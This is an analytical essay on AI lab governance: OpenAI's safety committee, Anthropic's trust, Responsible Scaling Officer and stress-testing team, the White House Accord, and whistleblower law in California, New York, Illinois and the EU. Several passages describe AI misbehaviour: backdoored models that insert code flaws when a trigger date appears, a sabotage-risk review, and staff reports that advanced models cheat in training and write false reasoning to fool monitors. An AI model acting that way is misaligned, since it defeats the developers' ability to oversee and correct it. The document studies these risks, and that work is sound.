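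According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, Christiano, as a senior technical adviser, will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. "Senior technical adviser" is his government title, so the recusals appear to apply to his government job and not to his committee work, where they would leave him with almost nothing to do. If so, the government can't use one of its most experienced evaluators to test models.

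Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement for a second Foundation-only director, with about a month to spare. OpenAI had added two directors in July, but they joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC has given outsiders very little to verify.

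### When Anthropic's board and trust must approve

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) normally see a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have approved it. Anthropic doesn't require any step, including a model's release, to wait for their response. The trust also receives regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards, and it can order an outside review.

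The rules are stricter when Anthropic defends going ahead by comparing its models' risks with those of its competitors' models. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this marginal-risk argument, its Risk Report must:

- compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors'
- explain how the comparison affected the risk assessment
- set out any benefits of continuing
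- describe what the company has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves only if the argument plays "a major role" in the decision. The extra approval makes sense because almost any developer can point to a more reckless rival, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

The policy doesn't define what counts as a major role, though, so the RSO, who interprets the policy, helps decide whether the executives' approval is enough. Directors and trustees receive the report either way, so they could challenge that decision, but only after the executives have given their approval.

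Timing also weakens the trust's veto as a check on releases. Risk Reports mainly cover models that customers are already using, so a refusal could easily come after launch, and the policy doesn't specify whether Anthropic would then have to withdraw the model. The special approval rule also doesn't mention the separate analyses of models launched between reports. The veto may therefore work better as a periodic check on whether to continue than as a barrier before each launch.

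GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the new Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Trustees who read them, like other readers, must therefore rely largely on the company's own account, although trustees also see the internal feedback.

Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, even without the trust's agreement, so the trustees can't protect their approval right just by voting to keep it. Their power over who sits on the board is stronger.

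### The effect of Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed in autumn 2026, sets out the trust's power over the board. The trust is supposed to have five independent trustees and holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public investors can't outvote the trust on those seats, so on these terms it keeps its main power after the listing, even if shareholders want faster launches.

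But the trust has less protection from the founders. The seven co-founders control Founder LLC, whose single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. A majority of the seven decides how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees who hold another special class of shares can together overrule the trust.

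Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan are two of the seven founders. If Kaplan is still the RSO, the two people whose risk decisions the trust is supposed to check also have two of the seven votes in Founder LLC. Amodei's sister Daniela, another founder, is Anthropic's president and chairs the board.

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly either. It has to act through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Those directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A director could cite that duty to defend either delaying a risky model or releasing it. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, can't consider stockholders' interests at all in a safety decision.

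### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A board committee could be a substantial change for a developer such as xAI, whose 2025 framework didn't clearly identify who approves a release.

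However, the accord does not specify who may halt a release. A committee with an approval right like OpenAI's would fit its description, but so would one that only reads an auditor's report twice a year. The accord also appears to set no deadlines. Trump called it morally binding, but NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. OpenAI already says its agreements with four outside assessors meet its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds this plausible, which partly reflects how little the accord demands.

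### Briefings, time and removal

Committees and trustees usually depend on management for information. OpenAI's leadership briefs the SSC on the test results for major releases. The committee's regular contact with the safety and security teams also helps. However, those employees work for the executives whose decisions they may be criticising.

Board members and executives who testified in the Musk trial described Altman's resistance to board oversight and alleged that he had been dishonest with senior leaders (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). When asked about such accusations, Altman mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of them.

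Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't show whether the jurors believed her. The board she described was not the SSC. Still, if an executive as senior as Murati could get a false account of a safety approval, part-time directors could too.

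The SSC also has little capacity to check what management tells it. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

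The Foundation could address this by using the company's staff and resources. The California agreement entitles it to them, free of charge, where it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides.

The committee members may also be easy to replace. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, which includes Altman and can presumably change the committee's membership. The California agreement named Kolter as the first chair after the restructuring but doesn't protect him or anyone else from removal. OpenAI would have to tell the attorney general if it reduced the committee's powers, but it might not have to if it replaced a stubborn member with a more compliant one.

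The Foundation's wealth is another source of pressure to approve releases. By September 2026 its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion, so a refusal that badly hurt the business would also shrink the money available for charity. Directors are not allowed to put stockholders' profits ahead of safety, but they could persuade themselves that the Foundation's grants serve the mission too.

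Defenders of these arrangements can reply that a veto often works without anyone using it. A manager who expects the committee to ask for more biology tests will run them before the meeting, or put off proposing the launch. Neither decision appears in the record as a refusal. Kolter's testimony offers some support, because most of the delays he described came from the committee's questions, and management accepted them.

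But a committee that asked for very little would also meet no resistance. To tell the difference, someone would have to compare what management first planned with what it launched, using drafts and minutes that OpenAI doesn't publish.

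## Assigned objectors and internal channels for dissent

Directors and trustees can ask about a problem only if someone below them has found and reported it. A developer can pay a few people to challenge its safety arguments, or it can open a channel for any employee to raise objections. Paid critics produce objections on schedule, but management chooses the critics. An open channel can reveal problems nobody thought to look for, but only if the people who notice them are willing to speak up.

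### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

The best-documented assigned objectors work on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which examines the company's own case that its models are safe. Evan Hubinger, who led the team, explained the job in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, soon after the company updated its policy in October 2024. That policy required Anthropic to ask internal teams for feedback on its capability and safeguard reports before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decided what to do with a model. Hubinger described the people who run the tests and build the safeguards as the first line of defence. His own team checked their work for holes.

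The team advises the executives who approve the model. It is not an internal audit function, and it doesn't appear to have any power to delay a launch.

The team runs its own experiments, which should make its criticism harder to dismiss. It builds "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, much as biologists give mice a disease to study it. In one project, the models inserted security flaws into code when the date in their prompt was in the following year, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A reviewer can check whether a proposed safety argument would wrongly clear such a model. Hubinger also expected these models to be useful if nobody could make a good safety case for a more advanced system, because the company would then need concrete evidence of danger to justify a pause.

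### The review of the 2025 sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published one of the team's reviews alongside the report it criticised, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act harmfully of its own accord and contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide what it was doing, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

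Daniel Ziegler and Hubinger wrote the internal review. Samuel Bowman said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the exercise, that the stress-testing team had the same information as the report's authors, checked their facts, and did its own analysis of many of the results. Anthropic also let the team read the passages cut from the public version and asked whether the cuts were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

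The reviewers accepted the conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it. Bowman said they also disagreed with some of the framing. The report's authors agreed with most of the criticism. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they published the report with the disagreements unresolved. The exercise is unusual because companies rarely let outsiders see their own staff criticise a safety argument.

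Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with the reviewers led them to revise their threat models substantially. This work also supported changes in how Anthropic trains its models. Opus 4's training had probably discouraged it from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which staff read to check for bad intentions. Anthropic moved away from this kind of training in newer models. The review did not lead to new safeguards for Opus 4 in the report, since the edits after the first full draft only clarified the existing situation.

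It's difficult to tell how much of this the internal team achieved. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes the report as acknowledging that Anthropic staff had misunderstood one another about how training affected the model's reasoning, and that this became clear only when METR, the outside reviewer, asked about it. Colleagues with full access had apparently not cleared up the confusion. They may have shared the assumptions of the people they were reviewing, which is a common weakness of internal critics.

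The exercise was also an easy test of whether Anthropic listens. Opus 4 was already on sale, and the policy did not require this report for a model at its level, so no decision depended on the review. Hardly anyone thought the model was likely to cause a catastrophe, either. The team had also reviewed Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 had not reached the capability threshold for stricter protections. That review did bear on a decision, but Anthropic gave it to METR and left it out of the published report.

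The practice has continued. METR (2026) received a draft of the team's review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders still have not seen a case in which the team rejected the main conclusion and the executives had to decide whether to go ahead.

Other developers have people who review safety evidence, but few whose job is clearly to argue against a launch. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models described "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the development team ran on test data it kept from the developers. This separation makes the tests more independent but doesn't require anyone to oppose the conclusion. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group questions the evidence but also recommends what to do, so its job is to weigh the case for a launch rather than to argue against it. Neither company appears to have published a signed critique like Ziegler and Hubinger's.

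### What the written frameworks promise

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, examined how far developers commit in writing to independent challenge. Their December 2025 paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gives reasons and suggested improvements for each score. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

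The median governance score, which includes who makes decisions and who can challenge them, was 20%. A company that matched the best performer on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most companies could score much higher just by copying their competitors.

The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% because they mentioned a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also found it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it.

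The researchers scored companies on whether written commitments were present and did not assess their quality. They acknowledge that scoring took judgement and that companies may not follow their written commitments. A company with fierce internal critics but a vague framework would score badly. Anthropic's high mark for the RSO reflects how well the position is described and doesn't measure how independent its holder is. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the study.

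### Experiments on assigned dissent

Even a well-designed objector role is useful only if assigned criticism improves decisions. Psychologists and management researchers have tested whether it does in laboratory experiments, usually with devil's advocacy, in which someone is told to criticise a proposal regardless of their own view.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments found that people who received a devil's advocate's critique made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. Dialectical inquiry, a more elaborate method in which the critic must also propose a rival plan, showed no clear advantage over the expert's recommendation. In some of these experiments, one person read a written critique and then decided alone, which is fairly close to the position of an executive reading a stress-testing review.

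Assigned criticism can be unpopular even when it improves decisions. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had 120 MBA students work in groups on a business case. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together. A chief executive could likewise be less willing to keep working with a critic whose advice had helped.

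Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers asked in 2001 whether a devil's advocate could replace someone who really disagreed. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose private opinion the group didn't know, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it. The sincere dissenter led people to more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates. In another experiment that year, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

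One reason may be that people can treat a devil's advocate's objection as role-play. A sincere dissenter risks some reputation and might be right, so the others have to work out why a sensible colleague disagrees.

Most of this research used students, but Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey got a similar result in 2002 with 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. They put participants in groups of three and measured how much each group sought information that supported the option it already preferred. Some groups contained a real difference of opinion, and some used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement reduced the bias more than devil's advocacy did.

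Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In 2006 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem that they could solve only by combining the different information each member held. When all three members initially favoured the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever found the best one. Groups did significantly better when their members disagreed at the start, even if all of them were wrong, apparently because disagreement made them discuss the evidence more thoroughly.

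This matters for launch decisions because the evidence is often scattered among staff in a similar way. The person who ran a biology test may not know that a colleague found the model cheating elsewhere. But the experiments leave out much of what makes it hard to object in a company. The participants usually met once, risked neither their jobs nor their shares by disagreeing, and worked on problems whose answers the researchers could judge. A developer, by contrast, seldom learns whether a release it cancelled would have caused harm.

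Nemeth's results probably understate the value of assigned objectors at AI developers. In her experiment, the sincere dissenter always spoke. In a company, a researcher with sincere doubts may decide that voicing them isn't worth the trouble. In that case, a devil's advocate is better than no dissenter. Anthropic's team also has expertise, months to work and its own evidence, none of which a student playing a role would have.

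A developer can also give the job of objecting to people who are already worried. Hubinger seems to be one of them. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger replied in public that Coxon was correct. Colleagues could not easily dismiss his criticism as a performance. Still, in Nemeth's study even the devil's advocate who was known to believe the argument had less effect than a dissenter with no assigned role, so colleagues may discount a critic whose job is to object. A developer therefore also needs to hear from employees who don't have that job.

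### One report through Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page describes three channels that an employee could use to raise concerns. One is an emergency system for incidents that involve harmful uses of Anthropic's services, another is a general forum for concerns and suggested safety improvements, and the third is an anonymous channel for reporting noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy. An engineer would use the third channel if, for example, she discovered that the company had omitted a serious known risk that the policy required a Risk Report to cover.

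Anthropic published the procedure for that channel in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an analysis by a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, explains that anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside company that runs reporting systems. Research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models also seem able to use the channel.

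The engineer writes her report on the outside platform and can attach documents. According to an Anthropic employee's 2024 description of the system, the platform issued a random password that let the reporter log in again, answer questions and read replies without giving a name. Reporters could also use it from a personal device and after leaving the company.

This hides her name but may not hide her identity. If only three people knew about the missing risk, the investigator can probably guess which of them reported it, and asking for more detail makes guessing easier. Her remaining protection is Anthropic's promise not to retaliate.

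Under the December 2025 procedure, the report went to the RSO or, if it concerned the RSO's own conduct, to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The RSO approves Risk Reports together with the chief executive, who is her brother, so an engineer who thought the two men had knowingly approved an incomplete Risk Report would have had to complain to the chief executive's sister. The July 2026 policy improves on this by letting the engineer choose who receives her report. It would be better still if one of the options were a director elected by the trust.

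The RSO both handles reports of noncompliance and interprets the policy, so an RSO who reads a requirement narrowly can conclude that the omission didn't breach it. The directors would still learn of the report in their next quarterly update, which could be three months away. They would hear sooner only if the company confirmed a breach serious enough to report promptly, and nothing in the procedure pauses a launch in the meantime.

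The channel also covers less than it once did, even though its rules have improved. It takes reports of breaches of Anthropic's safety policy, and the company has replaced some of that policy's firm commitments with judgements. An engineer could easily report that a required control was missing, but it is much harder to report that Anthropic's argument for low risk is unconvincing, because the executives can reply that they considered the argument and found it strong enough. Her objection would then be a disagreement rather than a report of a breach, and she would have to take it to the general forum or to her manager.

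### Procedures at OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, more than a year before Anthropic published its noncompliance procedure. The policy covers suspected misconduct generally, while Anthropic's document covers only breaches of its safety policy and leaves other wrongdoing to policies Anthropic had not published. OpenAI also accepts anonymous reports. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework directs staff to the same policy if they suspect a breach of the framework or are concerned about how the company implements it. This second ground should make it easier to complain about a bad judgement that broke no rule. OpenAI promises to track and investigate potential breaches, but the framework does not require quarterly reports on them to the company's directors.

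In December 2025, AIWI found that the other four of the six major AI companies it counted, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, had published nothing or only fragments about internal reporting procedures. They may well have had such procedures, and since January 2026 California law has required large developers to offer an anonymous channel. But an outsider could not check who received a report at these companies or what happened if the report was about that person.

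A company can publish a reporting procedure that nobody uses, so AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, how often retaliation followed, and how satisfied reporters were. These figures would need careful interpretation. A high share of anonymous reports could mean that staff don't trust management, and a low number of reports could mean either that little was wrong or that staff were afraid to report. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own reporting system, though it had not committed to publishing the results.

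Employees have some reason to be cautious about reporting internally. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that about 75% of people whose tips led to successful cases in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases it documented. The second figure would be high even if few internal reporters suffered retaliation, because most people report internally first and an employer can only punish someone it knows has complained. Both figures also come from financial misconduct cases, where the law is much clearer than it is for AI about what counts as wrongdoing.

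### Staff warnings in the press

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) says that some of them thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

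The sources worried that as models become more capable, they get better at cheating in training to earn rewards, even if that means bypassing safety restrictions. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the models' written reasoning, but the sources also worried that the most advanced models reveal less of it and sometimes write false explanations to satisfy their monitors. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

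An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that restricting a model to staff does not make it safe, and that the company was prepared to lose business by delaying or withholding a model, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Anthropic gave the example of a recent model whose initial training it said it had delayed to strengthen security, Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. IBTimes UK notes that executives did not respond to the specific claim about profit.

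Two dozen anonymous sources are too few to show what most staff at either company think, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than average. But two dozen is too many to dismiss as one or two disgruntled employees. The coverage doesn't show whether they raised their concerns internally first, so it doesn't prove that the internal channels failed. They may have had a full hearing, lost the argument and gone to the press because they still thought their company was wrong.

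The companies' leaders have openly expressed some of these fears. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of development. Infobae lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Some of the employees who spoke to Axios went further than the letter, which did not ask for an immediate pause.

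A noncompliance channel is of little use to those employees. Someone who believes that Anthropic should stop training new models isn't reporting a breach, because the policy allows the training, and an investigator could truthfully find no violation. The employee is objecting to a decision that the chief executive and a few colleagues are entitled to make. An employee can argue with them, ask a director or trustee to intervene, resign, as Coxon did, or talk to a reporter.

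## Protection by statute

An employee may lose her job for opposing a launch. The laws written for AI developers mainly protect people who report a problem, and they do much less for someone who only refuses to sign. In California, an employee who refuses without giving a reason has a claim only if going ahead would actually have broken the law. She is much better protected if she tells her manager why. New York protects refusals more broadly, and the European Union protects people in one role, data protection officer, from being penalized for doing their job.

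### Which employees SB 53 covers

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" developers and have extra duties. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, though the list is probably longer by now.

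The act gives its broadest protection to "covered employees". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the act, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a model causing death or injury after its developer loses control of it, and harm from someone stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

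Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group almost certainly meet that definition. It's less clear whether a security engineer or a researcher who trains the model does. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only staff who work on catastrophic risks. Courts may have to decide. The act leaves out contractors, outside evaluators and directors who aren't employees, so Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, has no protection under it.

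A covered employee can report a breach of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She is protected even if she is wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported. The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The danger provision may therefore not cover an employee who fears that criminals will use the model to run a huge cyberattack under their own direction.

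Employees without a safety role have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the labour code, as set out in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). It protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of a statute, rule or regulation, but it doesn't cover reports of danger alone.

SB 53 makes this older law more useful by turning some company promises into legal duties. A large developer must now comply with its own published safety framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. A product engineer who reports a breach of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is therefore reporting a suspected breach of California law. This may explain why Anthropic's policy on reporting noncompliance treats internal reports as legally protected. AIWI found the legal basis for this unclear when Anthropic published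 the policy in December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect.

### Where a report can go

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. She doesn't have to go to the company first. The act does not protect her if she tells a journalist or the public, even when the danger is imminent. The Institute for Law & AI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

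An official who receives a report may have little power to act on it. The attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework and seek up to $1 million per violation, but has no clear mandate to intervene when a model is dangerous and nobody has broken the law.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report.

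An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but she needs reasonable cause to sue over retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her. The act doesn't expressly stop a company from trying to find out who made a report. It also doesn't define a "reasonable" process, so a company could presumably have its own lawyers run the channel.

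From January 2027 the attorney general must also publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports the office has reviewed from covered employees. This could give outsiders a rough idea of how often safety staff report concerns to the state, though not of how often they object inside the company.

### An employee who withholds approval

Suppose a large developer needs approval from its head of biology testing before a release. She thinks the tests missed a serious risk, withholds her approval and tells nobody outside the company. The chief executive dismisses her and appoints a replacement, who approves the release.

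SB 53's employee provisions protect disclosing information, so they wouldn't help an employee who simply left a safety sign-off form unsigned. California's general law does cover refusals. Section 1102.5(c) of the Labor Code bars an employer from retaliating against someone for refusing to take part in an activity that would result in a breach of the law. But the employee would have to prove that the activity would actually have resulted in a breach.

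The California Court of Appeal's *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) shows how hard this can be. Patrick Nejadian was a senior health official in a programme that approved septic systems. After a wildfire, he refused to sign off on some homeowners' plans because he believed they broke the plumbing code. His managers approved the projects themselves, and his next performance review was worse. He sued over this and other treatment, and a jury awarded him almost $300,000.

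The appeal court reversed the judgment. It held that an employee who refuses must identify the specific activity and the specific law it would break, and that a judge then decides whether the activity would break that law. Nejadian had mostly referred to "the Code" in general. The code allowed exceptions after a fire, and he hadn't shown that the approvals went beyond them. His lawyer also argued that one approval broke the department's rebuilding guidelines, but the court held that guidelines weren't law.

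Nejadian had told his director that the approvals broke the code. If the jury had considered this as a protected report, he would have had to show only that he reasonably believed they did. But the trial judge sent the claim to the jury only as a refusal, so Nejadian had to prove an actual violation.

The head of biology testing has an advantage over Nejadian because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, whereas the guidelines of Nejadian's department had no legal force of their own. If the framework required a test before release and the company had skipped it, she could argue that approving the release would have broken the law. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

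It would work much less well if she thought the company had run the right tests but drawn the wrong conclusion. Frameworks usually leave that judgement to executives, so a release she considers reckless may comply fully with the framework. She might argue instead that her signature would have supported a false public statement about the model's risks. But SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances, so the company could reply that its executives honestly and reasonably disagreed with her.

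Suppose she had sent the chief executive a memo saying that the tests missed a way the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If she had reasonable cause to believe the danger was real and met the act's threshold, SB 53 would protect her even if she never contacted anyone outside the company, because the memo discloses information to a person with authority over her.

Her memos could be protected even if the company objects that writing them was her job. Section 1102.5 expressly protects reports that are part of an employee's duties. SB 53's provisions don't repeat those words, but they don't exclude such reports, and Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) cites an earlier California ruling that someone "simply doing her job" can make a protected report. It also shouldn't matter if the chief executive already knew about the gap. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v.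 Kolla's* (2023), the state's supreme court held that under section 1102.5 an employee can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows about it.

A safety officer in California who intends to refuse should therefore put the reason in writing and name the danger or the rule, so that the law can protect the report as well as the refusal.

### Proving retaliation

An employer rarely admits that it dismissed someone for objecting. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of opposing a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The paper argues that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

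SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the reports it covers. The employee must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Child-safety concerns probably wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but they might support a claim under the general law if the executive reasonably believed the product was illegal.

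If the head of biology testing were dismissed, her employer could still argue that it did so because she blocked the launch and would have dismissed her even without the memo. A court would then have to decide whether refusing to sign is a reason independent of the report that explained the refusal. She would have a good argument that it isn't, because the two are so closely connected, but SB 53 doesn't settle the question.

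An employee who sues can ask the court for a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues. She needs to show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage colleagues from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. The general whistleblower law also allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, paid to the employee. The Institute for Law & AI considers that penalty far too small to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although damages could add much more.

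Even a court order reinstating her wouldn't undo the release, because the company could launch the model on her replacement's signature before the court ruled.

The general law also excludes some disputes over trade secrets and legally privileged information, so a company may argue that it punished an employee for misusing confidential material. SB 53's own provisions contain no such exclusion.

### New York and Illinois

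New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It appears to leave employee protection to the state's existing labour law, which is much stronger than California's on refusals.

Section 740 of New York's labour law protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" an activity that she reasonably believes breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She doesn't have to prove an actual violation, and the law has no 50-person threshold. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors. A court can reinstate the employee, award lost pay and, if the employer acted maliciously, add punitive damages.

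If the head of biology testing worked in New York, she would have a plausible claim even if she had refused without writing a memo. A written reason would still help, since she would have to prove what she believed when she refused and that the company dismissed her for refusing. A court would also have to accept that withholding a signature counts as refusing to participate, which seems likely. The main limit is that an engineer in San Francisco probably can't use New York's employment law, even if the company also has a New York office, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

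Illinois, which has passed its own frontier AI law, also has a general Whistleblower Act. As amended from January 2025, the act protects employees who refuse to take part in anything they believe in good faith would break state or federal law. This test is easier to meet than California's because the employee can be mistaken about the law. The act also protects reports of serious public danger, but not refusals based on danger alone.

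### The EU's directive and its code of practice

The EU's Whistleblower Directive is binding, and member states implement it through their own statutes. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She can report a breach that has already happened or one that is very likely to happen.

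Employees may find it easier to frame a safety objection as a breach of the law in Europe than in California. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include large-scale threats to public health and safety. An employee who thinks a release would leave a serious risk unaddressed can report a suspected breach of that duty, even if her employer has followed its own framework.

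The directive also protects more people, including contractors, shareholders, directors, former staff, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. SB 53 does not protect relatives, although California's general law protects an employee whose family member has blown the whistle. Under the directive, employees can report inside the company or go straight to a regulator. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025. Employees can also go public if earlier reports produced no appropriate action within the time allowed, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

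If the head of biology testing reports a breach and is then treated badly, the law presumes retaliation, and her employer has to prove that it had good reason for what it did. But the directive defines retaliation as a response to a report or a public disclosure, so it doesn't protect a silent refusal. She would need to explain her refusal to someone in the company in a way that counts as an internal report. Workers in most EU countries also have some general protection against unjustified dismissal, which at-will employees in California lack.

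The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is voluntary. Signing it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, but not the only one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

In that chapter, signatories commit to define who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the organisation and to give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The code separates the people who manage risks as part of running the business from those who monitor and support that work. A company is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive in charge of monitoring isn't also responsible for research or product development. Anthropic's RSO in late 2025 was its chief science officer, so Anthropic would probably need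 to give the monitoring role to someone else or show compliance in another way.

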